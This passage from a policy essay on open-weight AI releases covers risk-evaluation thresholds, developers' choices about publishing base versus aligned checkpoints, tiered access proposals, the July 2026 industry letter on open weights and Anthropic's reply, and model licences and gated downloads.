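Cost explains part of the shortfall. Few developers could spend millions of dollars attacking their own model, and doing so would be disproportionate for a small one. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, argue in general terms that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. For a small base model, a reasonable minimum would be tests with solved examples and a short fine-tuning run, which cost little and would catch the kind of mistake in the bird quiz.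 Tse and colleagues suggest matching the effort to the model's ability, with the most intensive testing for models ahead of the leading closed ones and simpler checks for those well behind. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, later training, tools or mode of release changes materially. Publishing a base checkpoint after the aligned model would seem to count as such a change.

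Testing models after publication cannot easily make up for a lack of testing beforehand. Casper and colleagues note that the number of public models is already a major obstacle to understanding them, and that tests involving fine-tuning are especially expensive to run on thousands of models.

Governments could do some of this work, and they do not need the developer's permission to test public weights. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has apparently tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* reports that the model scored 46% in CAISI's test, against 63% for Claude Opus 4.6. Such a score helps to show how far open models trail closed ones, but it does not measure what DeepSeek's model could do after malicious training. The US government also has a voluntary programme for reviewing models' safety, but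 has disclosed little about it. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the programme apparently excludes open-weight models, whether Chinese or American.

### When each release becomes the baseline for the next

OpenAI justified its release partly by comparison with models already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this standard keeps changing, is tied to OpenAI's internal framework and is applied without outside oversight. They write that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The next developer could then cite those models to justify its own release.

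If each new model is compared only with the best open model, small increases can add up to an unacceptable level of risk. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of some dangerous skill, experts consider 80 unacceptable, and every developer may publish a model that beats the current best by no more than 3 points. If each release gains the full 3 points, the seventh scores 81, and its developer can truthfully say that it adds no more than any of the others did. Measurement error makes this even easier. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their tests have confidence intervals several points wide, so a tester could dismiss a real 3-point rise as noise each time.

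Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own approach. They advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, in case small increases across a series of releases add up to a dangerous level.

Critics of fixed risk limits argue that only marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already available, can justify withholding it, because withholding a model that adds no risk still deprives people of its benefits. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness against existing alternatives. Also, once one developer has published a model above a fixed limit, a more careful developer that respects the limit gives up its own release but may prevent little harm.

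That reply is sound for one developer deciding about one model, but weaker for developers as a group, because the existing alternatives are largely their own earlier releases. If no developer released a model scoring above 80, none could cite a model scoring 81 as precedent. A fixed threshold therefore helps most when many developers adopt it before anyone has released a model that exceeds it.

Özcan and colleagues call for common standards with clear thresholds for open release. Tse and colleagues propose "red lines", outcomes that developers should treat as unacceptable whatever other models can do, and they would set a lower capability limit for open weights than for closed models. The limit could rise if better defences, such as screening of DNA orders, let society tolerate a more capable model, but a rival's release alone would not raise it.

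A threshold also has to be set before the results come in, or a developer could adjust it to fit the model it wants to publish. METR recommends that developers publish defined thresholds and keep them the same across releases. Because new tests sometimes require revisions, it suggests as a compromise that developers update the thresholds regularly and share each update with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories some protection from antitrust law if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. This proposal would depend on thresholds fixed in advance, because without them the laboratories could not plan for the schedule and the evaluators would be under pressure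 to approve whatever was due.

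## How developers decide which checkpoints to publish

After a model passes its tests, the developer still has to decide which checkpoints to publish, in which sizes, when and to whom. No industry-wide rule covers these decisions, and developers have made them differently since the first public dispute over a language model's weights in 2019.

### From GPT-2 to a gradient of release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a base model whose largest version had 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions, but OpenAI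 did not fully control the timetable, because in August two graduate students published a model of the full size that they had trained themselves on similar data.

In February 2023, Meta limited access to the first Llama, a set of base models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and Meta could no longer control who had them. That July, it published Llama 2, in base and aligned versions, for almost anyone who accepted its licence.

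Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2, placed choices like these on a single scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A developer can keep a system fully closed, release it in stages, host it for people to use, offer it through an API, let people download it, or publish everything including the data and code. More open releases let more outsiders audit the system but give the developer less control over the risks. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also treated openness as a gradient in its report on published weights, according to *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (Venzke, 2024). The agency recommended that the government invest in monitoring risks and benefits rather than restrict publication.

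The scale does not distinguish between base and aligned weights, so a developer that has both must choose a position on it for each.

### The options for a base checkpoint

The simplest option is to withhold the base checkpoint and publish only the aligned model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Users still get a working assistant, but researchers lose the unaligned starting point that alignment experiments need. Withholding the base checkpoint probably adds little safety as long as people can easily remove an aligned model's refusals.

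A developer can also publish base weights only for its smaller models. With Qwen 3, Alibaba published the base versions of models with up to 30 billion parameters, but not of its 32-billion and 235-billion models. This practice suits most training research better than it suits a team trying to build a strong product in a neglected language.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that governments should require large AI laboratories to publish "analog" models. These are scaled-down versions of the laboratories' largest private models, trained similarly and distilled from them, meaning that the small model learns from the large one's outputs. Outsiders could use the analog to check safety and study the inner workings of a model they cannot download. Upadhyay and colleagues present this as regulation that would also promote innovation, since legislators have shelved most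 proposals that seemed to sacrifice one for the other.

The scheme depends on findings from the small model also holding for the large one. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards exposes more dangerous capability in larger models, so a reassuring result from a small analog might not hold for its parent. If the parent was an aligned model, the analog would also be a poor substitute for a base checkpoint, because it would have been trained on an assistant's answers.

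Gating, the method Meta used for the first Llama, requires people to identify themselves, accept terms or wait for approval before they can download the weights. It discourages casual users and gives the developer a list of recipients. It works only as long as every recipient keeps the weights private.

Delaying a release gives the developer time for more tests and defenders time to prepare. The American company Thinking Machines published its large Inkling model in July 2026 and previewed a smaller one whose weights would follow after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company later published Inkling-Small, with 276 billion weights, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. A developer can also publish a base model and its aligned version on different dates and use the time between them to test the base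 separately. Ant published the two versions of Ling-3.0-tiny nine days apart.

Other developers publish the base and aligned weights together, so users can compare them from the first day and the developer can assess them as a pair.

The most open choice is to publish the full training record, including data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. This helps researchers most, but it may also help people with bad intentions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that publishing training data alongside a model can make the model easier to retrain or repurpose. They want research funders to find out which parts of a release contribute most to real risk. The answer probably depends on the data. For example, a filtered dataset shows what the model was trained on, but does not include the dangerous text the developer removed.

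### What developers have published

The table shows how 12 developers have treated the base model of a large open-weight release. Several rows describe models from 2025, and a developer may treat its next model differently.

| Developer | Model and number of weights | Published | Is the base model public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, about 120 billion | August 2025 | No |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | April 2025 | Yes |
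| Google | Gemma 3, 27 billion | March 2025 | Yes |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3, 675 billion | December 2025 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3, 235 billion | April 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion | August 2025 | Yes |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, 1 trillion | July 2025 | Yes |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | July 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, 124 billion | August 2026 | Yes, as three checkpoints |
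| Thinking Machines | Inkling, 975 billion | July 2026 | None listed on 17 July 2026 |
| MBZUAI | K2 Horizon, 375 billion | September 2026 | Announced as fully open; separate base checkpoint unconfirmed |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3, 32 billion | November 2025 | Yes, with the training record |
| Marin | Marin 32B, 32 billion | October 2025 | Yes |

Neither a model's size nor its developer's nationality explains which base models get published. Moonshot published a base model with a trillion parameters, while OpenAI withheld one with about 120 billion. DeepSeek and Alibaba, both Chinese companies, made opposite choices about publishing the base versions of their largest models. Meta published the base weights of Llama 4 Maverick but delayed every version of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

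It can be hard to tell from news coverage what a developer has released, as with Kimi K3. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery, in *Open weights, open questions*, reports that Moonshot put the model's full weights on Hugging Face on 27 July, in a repository of about 1.56 terabytes. That is a little over half a byte per weight, so the repository appears to hold only one version of the model. In such reports, "full weights" means all the numbers that make up a model, not checkpoints from every training stage.

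The word "base" causes similar confusion. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Thinking Machines' description of Inkling as "a good open-weights base for customization". By this the company meant a starting point for customers. On 17 July, the Inkling model card listed the same model in two number formats and described it as suitable for conversation and following instructions. By then, a Hugging Face user had asked in a discussion whether the company would also publish the base weights.

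Developers can also announce a model as open before they have published all the files. The Institute of Foundation Models at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, launched K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026 as six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights. MBZUAI (2026) announced that it was releasing every model with its weights, code, training data and methodology. But a day later, the model card *K2 Horizon 32B FP8* described the available weights as the result of a first training stage and promised the final checkpoint, the intermediate checkpoints and the training code for later. The card for a smaller model, MBZUAI's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, describes the intermediate checkpoints as already released. The news site tbreak was more cautious about the data, writing that the institute would provide "data-construction recipes or training data", and a recipe alone would not let outsiders trace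 the data a model was trained on.

### Stated reasons and likely motives

Developers who publish the whole training record usually justify it on scientific grounds. Eric Xing, who founded the institute behind K2 Horizon, told tbreak that science works when others can see the data, follow the method and reproduce the result. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay says in an article from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, that open weights let people run a model, while open source lets them decide whether to trust it and build the next one.

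Thinking Machines says on Inkling's model card that it released the model to support research, fine-tuning and other companies' products. The company also sells fine-tuning through its Tinker service, where Inkling was available at launch, and open weights presumably help bring customers to it. Some of those customers would prefer to start from a base model, so this motive might have favoured publishing one and cannot explain why the July card listed none.

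Özcan and colleagues describe a broader version of this strategy, in which a company gives away one kind of AI to make it a cheap commodity. This encourages others to build on it and can raise demand for the company's other products. Some developers also believe that public scrutiny reveals safety problems that internal tests miss.

Meta's stated reasons for releasing or withholding models have changed as its models have improved. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes that Meta once presented open models as a way to control its own destiny, and later cited "novel safety concerns" for withholding its most capable ones. Both reasons may be sincere, but they also suit Meta's commercial interests, since it first wanted to avoid depending on rivals' models and later had expensive models of its own to protect.

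Fear of copying is a likely motive for withholding weights. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, writes that the leading laboratories keep even their older models private partly because they fear that competitors will distil them. The same fear may lead developers to withhold base checkpoints, though this is an inference from the institute's claim. A rival can already distil an aligned open model by running it and training on its answers. With the base weights, it could also try its own alignment methods on a strong model without paying for pretraining, and compare the base and aligned weights to see what the developer's later training had changed. A developer that regards its alignment methods as its main advantage might therefore publish the aligned weights and keep the base private, even if it saw no safety reason to do so.

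### Is there a norm?

Under a norm, developers would expect certain conduct of each other and would face consequences for departing from it. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when to publish the weights of advanced models. Company frameworks, outside guidance, model cards and custom each cover part of that decision.

Safety frameworks are the most formal of these. They describe which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. But each company writes its own framework and can change it. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own framework, which doesn't promise to disclose one. They write that Mistral had published only a method for filtering what users type in, with no tests of capability. Outsiders generally can't check whether a company has followed its framework, so the company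 may face no consequences for breaking it.

The most detailed outside guidance comes from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) sorts models by capability and by how the developer releases them. For the most capable models, it advises developers to start with staged or restricted access before considering open release. The guidance is voluntary, and the weights of Kimi K3, which came close to the best closed models, were downloadable 11 days after launch.

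Model cards are a better candidate, because almost every developer publishes one and users notice when it is missing. Their contents vary. Inkling's card reports that Thinking Machines tested variants with their refusals suppressed, to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. Models with open weights need this kind of test. The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond what was "already available in the open-weight ecosystem". The card gives scores for how well the released version refuses harmful requests, including 98.6% on a test called StrongREJECT, but none for the variants with suppressed refusals, so readers have to trust the company's conclusion about the added risk.

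Custom may have had the most influence on what developers publish. In August 2025 AI Frontiers described an "unspoken consensus" among American companies to publish weaker models and keep their best ones closed. OpenAI, for instance, approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models, and released the stronger GPT-5 two days later. This custom lets a company argue that its open model adds little risk, but it applies only to companies that have a stronger closed model to sell. Kimi K3 made the custom harder to maintain. ComplexDiscovery cites a score of 57 for K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, about three points behind the strongest closed model at the end of July 2026.

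None of this amounts to a norm for base checkpoints. The closest thing to one is an expectation among users, who publicly ask for base weights when a developer leaves them out. Ant released base weights within days of one such request. Developers that refuse seem to lose little beyond some goodwill among researchers.

### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* proposes replacing each company's own judgement with a tiered system, in which a model's openness depends on how safe its developer can show it to be.

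First, public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would define specific threats, set risk thresholds and publish the methods for testing against them. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure would help, since AI researchers may not know which steps in an attack are hard. Özcan and colleagues use two reports on biology to show why this is difficult. The US National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools and found they could not yet design a pandemic virus on their own. RAND looked mainly at language models and was much more alarmed. Both agreed that misuse still required expertise, but the reports would lead a government to watch different things.

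The developer would then test its model before release and make a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about the model to evidence. The result would determine how people could access the model.

| Result of the assessment | Form of access |
|---|---|
| Risk below the thresholds, as for most current models | Anyone may download the weights |
| Risk above a threshold, but a clear benefit to science | Only vetted researchers may download the weights |
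| Weights too risky to hand over, but supervised use acceptable | Researchers work with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the weights on the host's machines |
| No safe form of release | The developer does not release the model |

*Beyond the Binary* describes these forms of access but does not define the exact boundary between the middle two. It cites medical databases such as UK Biobank, where researchers apply for access and must meet security standards, as a precedent for vetted downloads. A model could move to a more open tier later if better tracing or watermarking methods made its release safer. Governments would meanwhile prepare for misuse, for example by tightening controls on laboratory materials and simulating attacks that involve open models.

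Vetted downloads have the most obvious weakness, which is that a single leak can defeat them. This happened with the first Llama, even though Meta vetted applicants. UK Biobank's data could also leak, but they describe particular people and lose some of their value as they age, while a leaked model gives every recipient the same abilities as the approved researchers. Sandboxes avoid this problem, but they require money and staff and limit the research. A team that wants to continue pretraining a base model needs far more computing power than a sandbox is likely to provide, and it usually wants to keep the resulting model.

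A second difficulty is that the proposal sets no thresholds, leaving them to institutes that, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, differ in their priorities and mandates. Formal international standards would take longer to write than models take to improve. Until governments agree, a developer in one country can publish what a developer in another withholds. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic applied extra protections to Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that beat it on general benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect, because a model can do better on general benchmarks and worse on dangerous biology. But nobody could compare the two models on dangerous biology, because Anthropic had not disclosed its tests.

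Tiers could also leave most of the world without the best models. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that safety may require it. Universities in poor countries would be the first affected if "vetted" came to mean affiliated with a well-known institution.

### The letter of July 2026

The disagreement over open weights intensified in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces this to the launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as American models at a fraction of the cost. A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build it, and the administration was considering sanctions. Moonshot denied the accusation. On 22 July, nearly 200 startups, many of which relied on Chinese open models because they were cheap, wrote to the government opposing a ban on them.

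Two days later, a group led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Counts of its signatories differ because companies kept joining. ComplexDiscovery counted 25 on the first day and 77 by 28 July, while the newsletter article *Cui Bono* reported more than 270 within two weeks. OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but soon joined. Amazon was still absent on 28 July but appears on a later copy. Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it as the only leading AI laboratory to decline.

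The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use AI without training a model from scratch or paying top prices for simple tasks. They say competition among those who adapt and host the models would lower prices, and customers could keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that closed models also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure. They add that open weights let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. They ask the government to fund computing power and shared datasets, avoid premature restrictions, and address unlawful distillation through targeted laws.

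In Anthropic's reply on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not address his two main worries. He worried most that an authoritarian state might build more powerful AI than the United States, which it could do without publishing anything. He also worried about misuse in cyber or biological attacks, which legitimate American businesses were unlikely to carry out. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

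Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen some competition and give customers more control. But the signatories assume that attackers and defenders with similar models will roughly balance, and he doubted this for biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in a good case. Software is more favourable to defenders because a company can often fix a flaw within days of finding it. The signatories could therefore be right about software and Amodei about biology.

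Amodei wanted tests to settle whether open models add risk, but they can answer only part of that question. A test can show that a model can plan a dangerous experiment, but whether its release helps defenders or attackers more depends on how fast hospitals, software companies and governments respond. Amodei acknowledged that tests would also have to cover Chinese developers to be effective. He thought this possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

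MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that any good reason for the government to supervise the safety of closed models also applies to open ones. MacCarthy rejects the objection that reviewing open models is pointless because anyone can remove their guardrails. That objection applies only to tests that leave the models' refusals in place.

Both camps had money at stake. ComplexDiscovery points out that Nvidia sells the hardware that people use to run open models, and that venture capital firms fund startups that cannot afford the best closed models. *Cui Bono* observes that chip controls and action against distillation would protect Anthropic's investment in its own models. These interests help explain who signed, but they do not show which side is right about the risks.

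### The case against precaution

A guest commentary in AI Frontiers had made a fuller argument for openness a year earlier. It acknowledges that open models are easier to misuse than equivalent closed ones, but argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Those measures need not involve the model. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, social networks can remove posts, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons.

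The essay also argues that regulators should consider how confident they are in an estimate of harm, as well as how likely and severe the harm would be. In 2025 experts disagreed widely about most of the catastrophic risks, so on this view a restriction would cause a definite harm to avoid a speculative one. The definite harm would be dependence on a few companies for a basic technology, which the essay calls "digital feudalism". It adds that rules written around closed models burden open developers more, because a company cannot monitor or suspend users once it has released its weights.

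The essay's reasoning still deserves attention, but some of its evidence is out of date. Its claim that the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages" predates reports that a closed model found vulnerabilities in every major operating system, and open models have since moved closer to the leading ones. Requiring confident evidence is also a problem when publication is irreversible, because the best evidence about a model's harms may come from its use, and by then nobody can withdraw it.

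The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that text is not the main obstacle to making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, because a person also needs practical skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and has to avoid detection. It adds that closed models could supply much of the same text, and that foreign open models would remain available whatever the United States did. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which few novices finished the core tasks with or without a model, is consistent with the claim about text. The claim about foreign models concerns marginal risk and holds only while those models are about as capable as the ones Americans would withhold. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* goes further and contends that fear of open models is already causing the United States to lose ground to China.

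The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the opposite view in *AI #179 Part 2*, where he calls open models at the frontier unsafe and beyond fixing in a section heading. Discussing a bill in Congress, he argues that no law can both let anyone upload any model under all circumstances and prevent models from causing catastrophic harm. His argument is hard to fault if a sufficiently dangerous model is possible. Most of the letter's supporters would probably reply that no such model exists yet, so the dispute is partly about when to write a rule restricting releases.

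The two sides are closer on testing than their rhetoric suggests. The AI Frontiers essay says that governments could, if necessary, require developers of leading models to obtain outside evaluations, share the results with a public institute and document their decision to publish. Amodei wants testing to be mandatory. They differ over what should follow a bad result. Under the essay's proposal, the developer would have to explain its decision, and the government would need strong evidence to block publication. Amodei's reply doesn't say what should happen when a model fails, but a mandatory test with no consequence for failing would add little to what the essay already accepts.

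### Releasing on a schedule

Most of these proposals concern when a developer should withhold a model. The Manhattan Institute's plan, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, is unusual because it would require some developers to publish. American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Under the plan, they would receive that protection in exchange for releasing independently tested open-weight models on a schedule.

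The plan responds to the complaint that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so a company that builds on one cannot know whether a successor will follow. Chinese developers have filled the gap. The think tank cites Hugging Face figures that attribute 41% of downloads between February 2025 and February 2026 to Chinese models and 36.5% to American ones. It expects regular American releases to bring the same competition among hosts that has pushed the price of Chinese models towards the cost of computing.

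Gupta and colleagues admit that the models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and different enough from the laboratories' best products to protect their intellectual property. They believe such models exist but that the range is narrow. That range may be shrinking. If the best Chinese open model is only a few points behind the best closed one, an American model competitive with it will also be near the frontier, where a risk evaluation is hardest to pass and the laboratory has most to lose. A laboratory could also decline the antitrust protection and publish nothing.

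Hardly anyone in these debates distinguishes base weights from aligned ones. The July letter refers only to "open weight models", and Amodei's tests would apply to sufficiently capable models. A base checkpoint tested with bare questions could fall below the limit while an aligned version from the same pretraining exceeded it. A laboratory required to release capable open-weight models could comply by publishing only the aligned weights, which would satisfy a company that wants a cheap assistant but not one that wants to continue pretraining in Latvian. A rule meant to cover base models would have to name the checkpoints it applies to and specify how much fine-tuning testers should do first.

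## Licences and download gates

Developers normally publish checkpoints with a licence, which lets others use the files under set conditions. Some also gate the download, restricting who can get the files, as Meta did with the first Llama. Neither a licence nor a gate changes what the model can do, so a base model whose licence forbids fraud will still complete a fraudulent email. At most, the licence gives the developer a legal claim against the user, whom the developer would first have to identify.

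### What the main licences allow

The table compares what different licences let someone do with a base model.

| Licence | Fine-tune it | Share copies | Host it for customers | Train another model on its outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 and MIT | Yes | Yes, with the licence text and notices | Yes | Not restricted |
| RAIL family | Yes | Yes, if the use restrictions go with the copy | Yes, for permitted uses | Yes, but the restrictions also cover a model trained to imitate the original |
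| Llama community licence | Yes, within Meta's use policy | Yes, with the licence; a derived model's name must begin with "Llama" | Yes, but the largest companies need Meta's permission | Barred at first; allowed since Llama 3.1 under the same naming rule |
| OpenMDW 1.1 | Yes | Yes, with the licence text and notices | Yes | Expressly unrestricted |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | Yes, with the notices | Yes, but most commercial hosts need an agreement with Moonshot | Not restricted |

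Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences written for software before today's language models existed. They let anyone use, change and sell the files for any purpose. Apache 2.0 also grants rights under the developer's patents, but a user who sues claiming that the licensed work infringes a patent loses those rights. OpenEuroLLM chose Apache 2.0 for Prelude 9B, so a company may continue pretraining it in Latvian, keep the new weights private and charge for access.

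A developer cannot easily combine a permissive licence with a list of forbidden uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that such a list conflicts with Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights and already sets out every condition on redistribution.

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), first proposed in 2018, include a list of prohibited uses. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) quotes one that forbids using a model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". Anyone who passes on the model, or a version of it, must pass on the restrictions too. Under this licence, a hospital could continue pretraining a base model on medical text but could not use the result to advise patients. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow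 and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories had such clauses by the end of 2023, including BLOOM, a large multilingual base model.

Meta's community licence for Llama adds commercial restrictions to a use policy. A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs separate permission. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that the licence also bars people from using Llama to train competing models, but this is true only of Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 models. Since Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, a laboratory can use a Llama base model to generate varied training text for its own model, but if it publishes that model, the name has to begin with "Llama".

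### A licence written for models

Software licences do not clearly cover some parts of a model release, such as weights and datasets. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, released OpenMDW 1.1 on 28 May to deal with this. Dolan (2026), the foundation's legal head, writes in *For Approval* that academics had found it complicated to choose a licence for each part of a release. OpenMDW covers the model and any data, documentation and software supplied under it. It grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, so users need not work out which right applies to which file.

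Under the OpenMDW licence, the developer still chooses what to include in a release. The lawyer Pamela Chestek (2026) pointed this out when the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, reviewed the text. A developer can publish aligned weights under OpenMDW and withhold the base checkpoint and the training data.

The most disputed clause ends all of a user's rights under the licence if they sue anyone alleging that the materials infringe a patent or copyright, unless they are responding to a similar suit. For example, a novelist who uses an OpenMDW base model and finds that it reproduces pages of her book would lose permission to use the model if she sued the developer for infringement. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that some open-source programmers may object to this clause because they believe model developers have misused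 their code as training data. He saw no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW over Apache 2.0. Nvidia, however, had put 19 models under version 1.1 of OpenMDW by August, according to Dolan.

A developer cannot license rights it does not hold. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Books3, a training dataset of 196,640 pirated books that circulated under an MIT label without permission from the authors or publishers. OpenMDW makes users responsible for clearing any rights held by others.

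### Kimi K3's terms

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under the MIT licence with one addition, a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Kimi K3 licence keeps that rule and adds one for companies that sell access to models. The licence is still free of charge and lets anyone who meets its conditions use, modify, fine-tune, redistribute and sell K3.

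The new rule applies to "Model as a Service" businesses, which let third parties run or fine-tune a model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If a company and its affiliates run such a business and together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The rule also covers models derived from K3, including fine-tuned versions.

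The limit counts the whole group's revenue, however little of it comes from K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the limit "comically low" and says almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Amazon, whose Bedrock catalogue now includes K3, is far above the limit.

Companies do not count as model hosts if they only build K3 into a specific product feature or relay requests to another host. Their products must still display "Kimi K3" prominently if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Neither rule applies to internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners. A bank of any size could therefore run K3 for its own staff without an agreement.

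K3's licence does not restrict training on the model's outputs, but a host can add its own terms. Databricks, a data and AI company, forbids customers from using the Kimi models it offers, or their outputs, to build competing products. A Databricks customer may therefore have less freedom than someone who downloads the weights.

Moonshot published a base checkpoint of K2, but there is no sign that it did the same for K3. The K3 licence does not mention one, and the repository's labels include "conversational", which suggests an aligned model.

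### Who owns the weights?

Developers usually enforce software licences through copyright. Copying a protected program without permission is infringement, so people who break a licence's conditions can face a lawsuit even if they never signed anything. This works only if copyright protects what they copied, and Henderson and Lemley think US copyright law probably does not protect model weights.

US copyright may not protect model weights. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produced without a person's creative control. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an algorithm sets the billions of weights. US copyright also does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

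Copyright protects compiled software even though people cannot readily read its ones and zeros. Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled software because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a database, since the United States has no separate database right and collecting whatever is available online takes little creative selection. Copyright may well protect the software that runs a model, but users can switch to other software. In 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found no settled precedent on whether copyright protects weights.

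If Henderson and Lemley are right, a developer that relies on use restrictions would lose its main means of enforcing them. Users of a permissively licensed model would be little affected, because they would need no copyright permission anyway.

A developer could turn to contract law, which does not require copyright but binds only people who agreed to the terms. US courts readily accept a click on an "I agree" button as agreement. They disagree about whether a contract can forbid copying material that copyright does not protect. A federal appeals court allowed this in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), and many courts followed. Recently, some appeals courts have been more willing to hold that federal copyright law overrides such contracts. Bans on training competing models are harder to defend than bans on harmful uses, because a court may also find a ban on competition anticompetitive.

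As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse. Public authorities had used other laws. San Francisco's city attorney, for example, sued companies that had altered open image models to make sexual images of people without their consent.

### How a gated download works

A download gate gives the developer a record that each user accepted the terms, which the developer needs for a contract claim.

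1. The user creates an account and opens the model's page, which describes the model but does not yet let them download it.
2. The user fills in a form. The developer receives the user's name and email address and can ask for more, such as an employer, a country or the intended use.
3. The user accepts the licence.
4. The developer approves the request, either automatically or after reading it.
5. The user creates an access token, a string of characters that identifies the account, and gives it to the download program. Hugging Face checks that the account has approval and sends the files.

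The downloaded files run without the access token. If the developer later withdraws its approval, the user keeps the copy but cannot download the model again.

Suppose Ana gets approval for a gated base model and uploads the files to her own public page, with no gate or licence. Ben downloads them. Ana has broken her agreement, so the developer can sue her if it can identify her. Ben never agreed to anything, so the developer can probably act against him only if it has copyright in the weights or another right that does not depend on his consent. Getting Ana's page taken down would not affect Ben's copy.

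Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence terms changed or missing. After the first Llama leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests over unofficial copies. It eventually gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the requests.

### Whether the terms travel with the model

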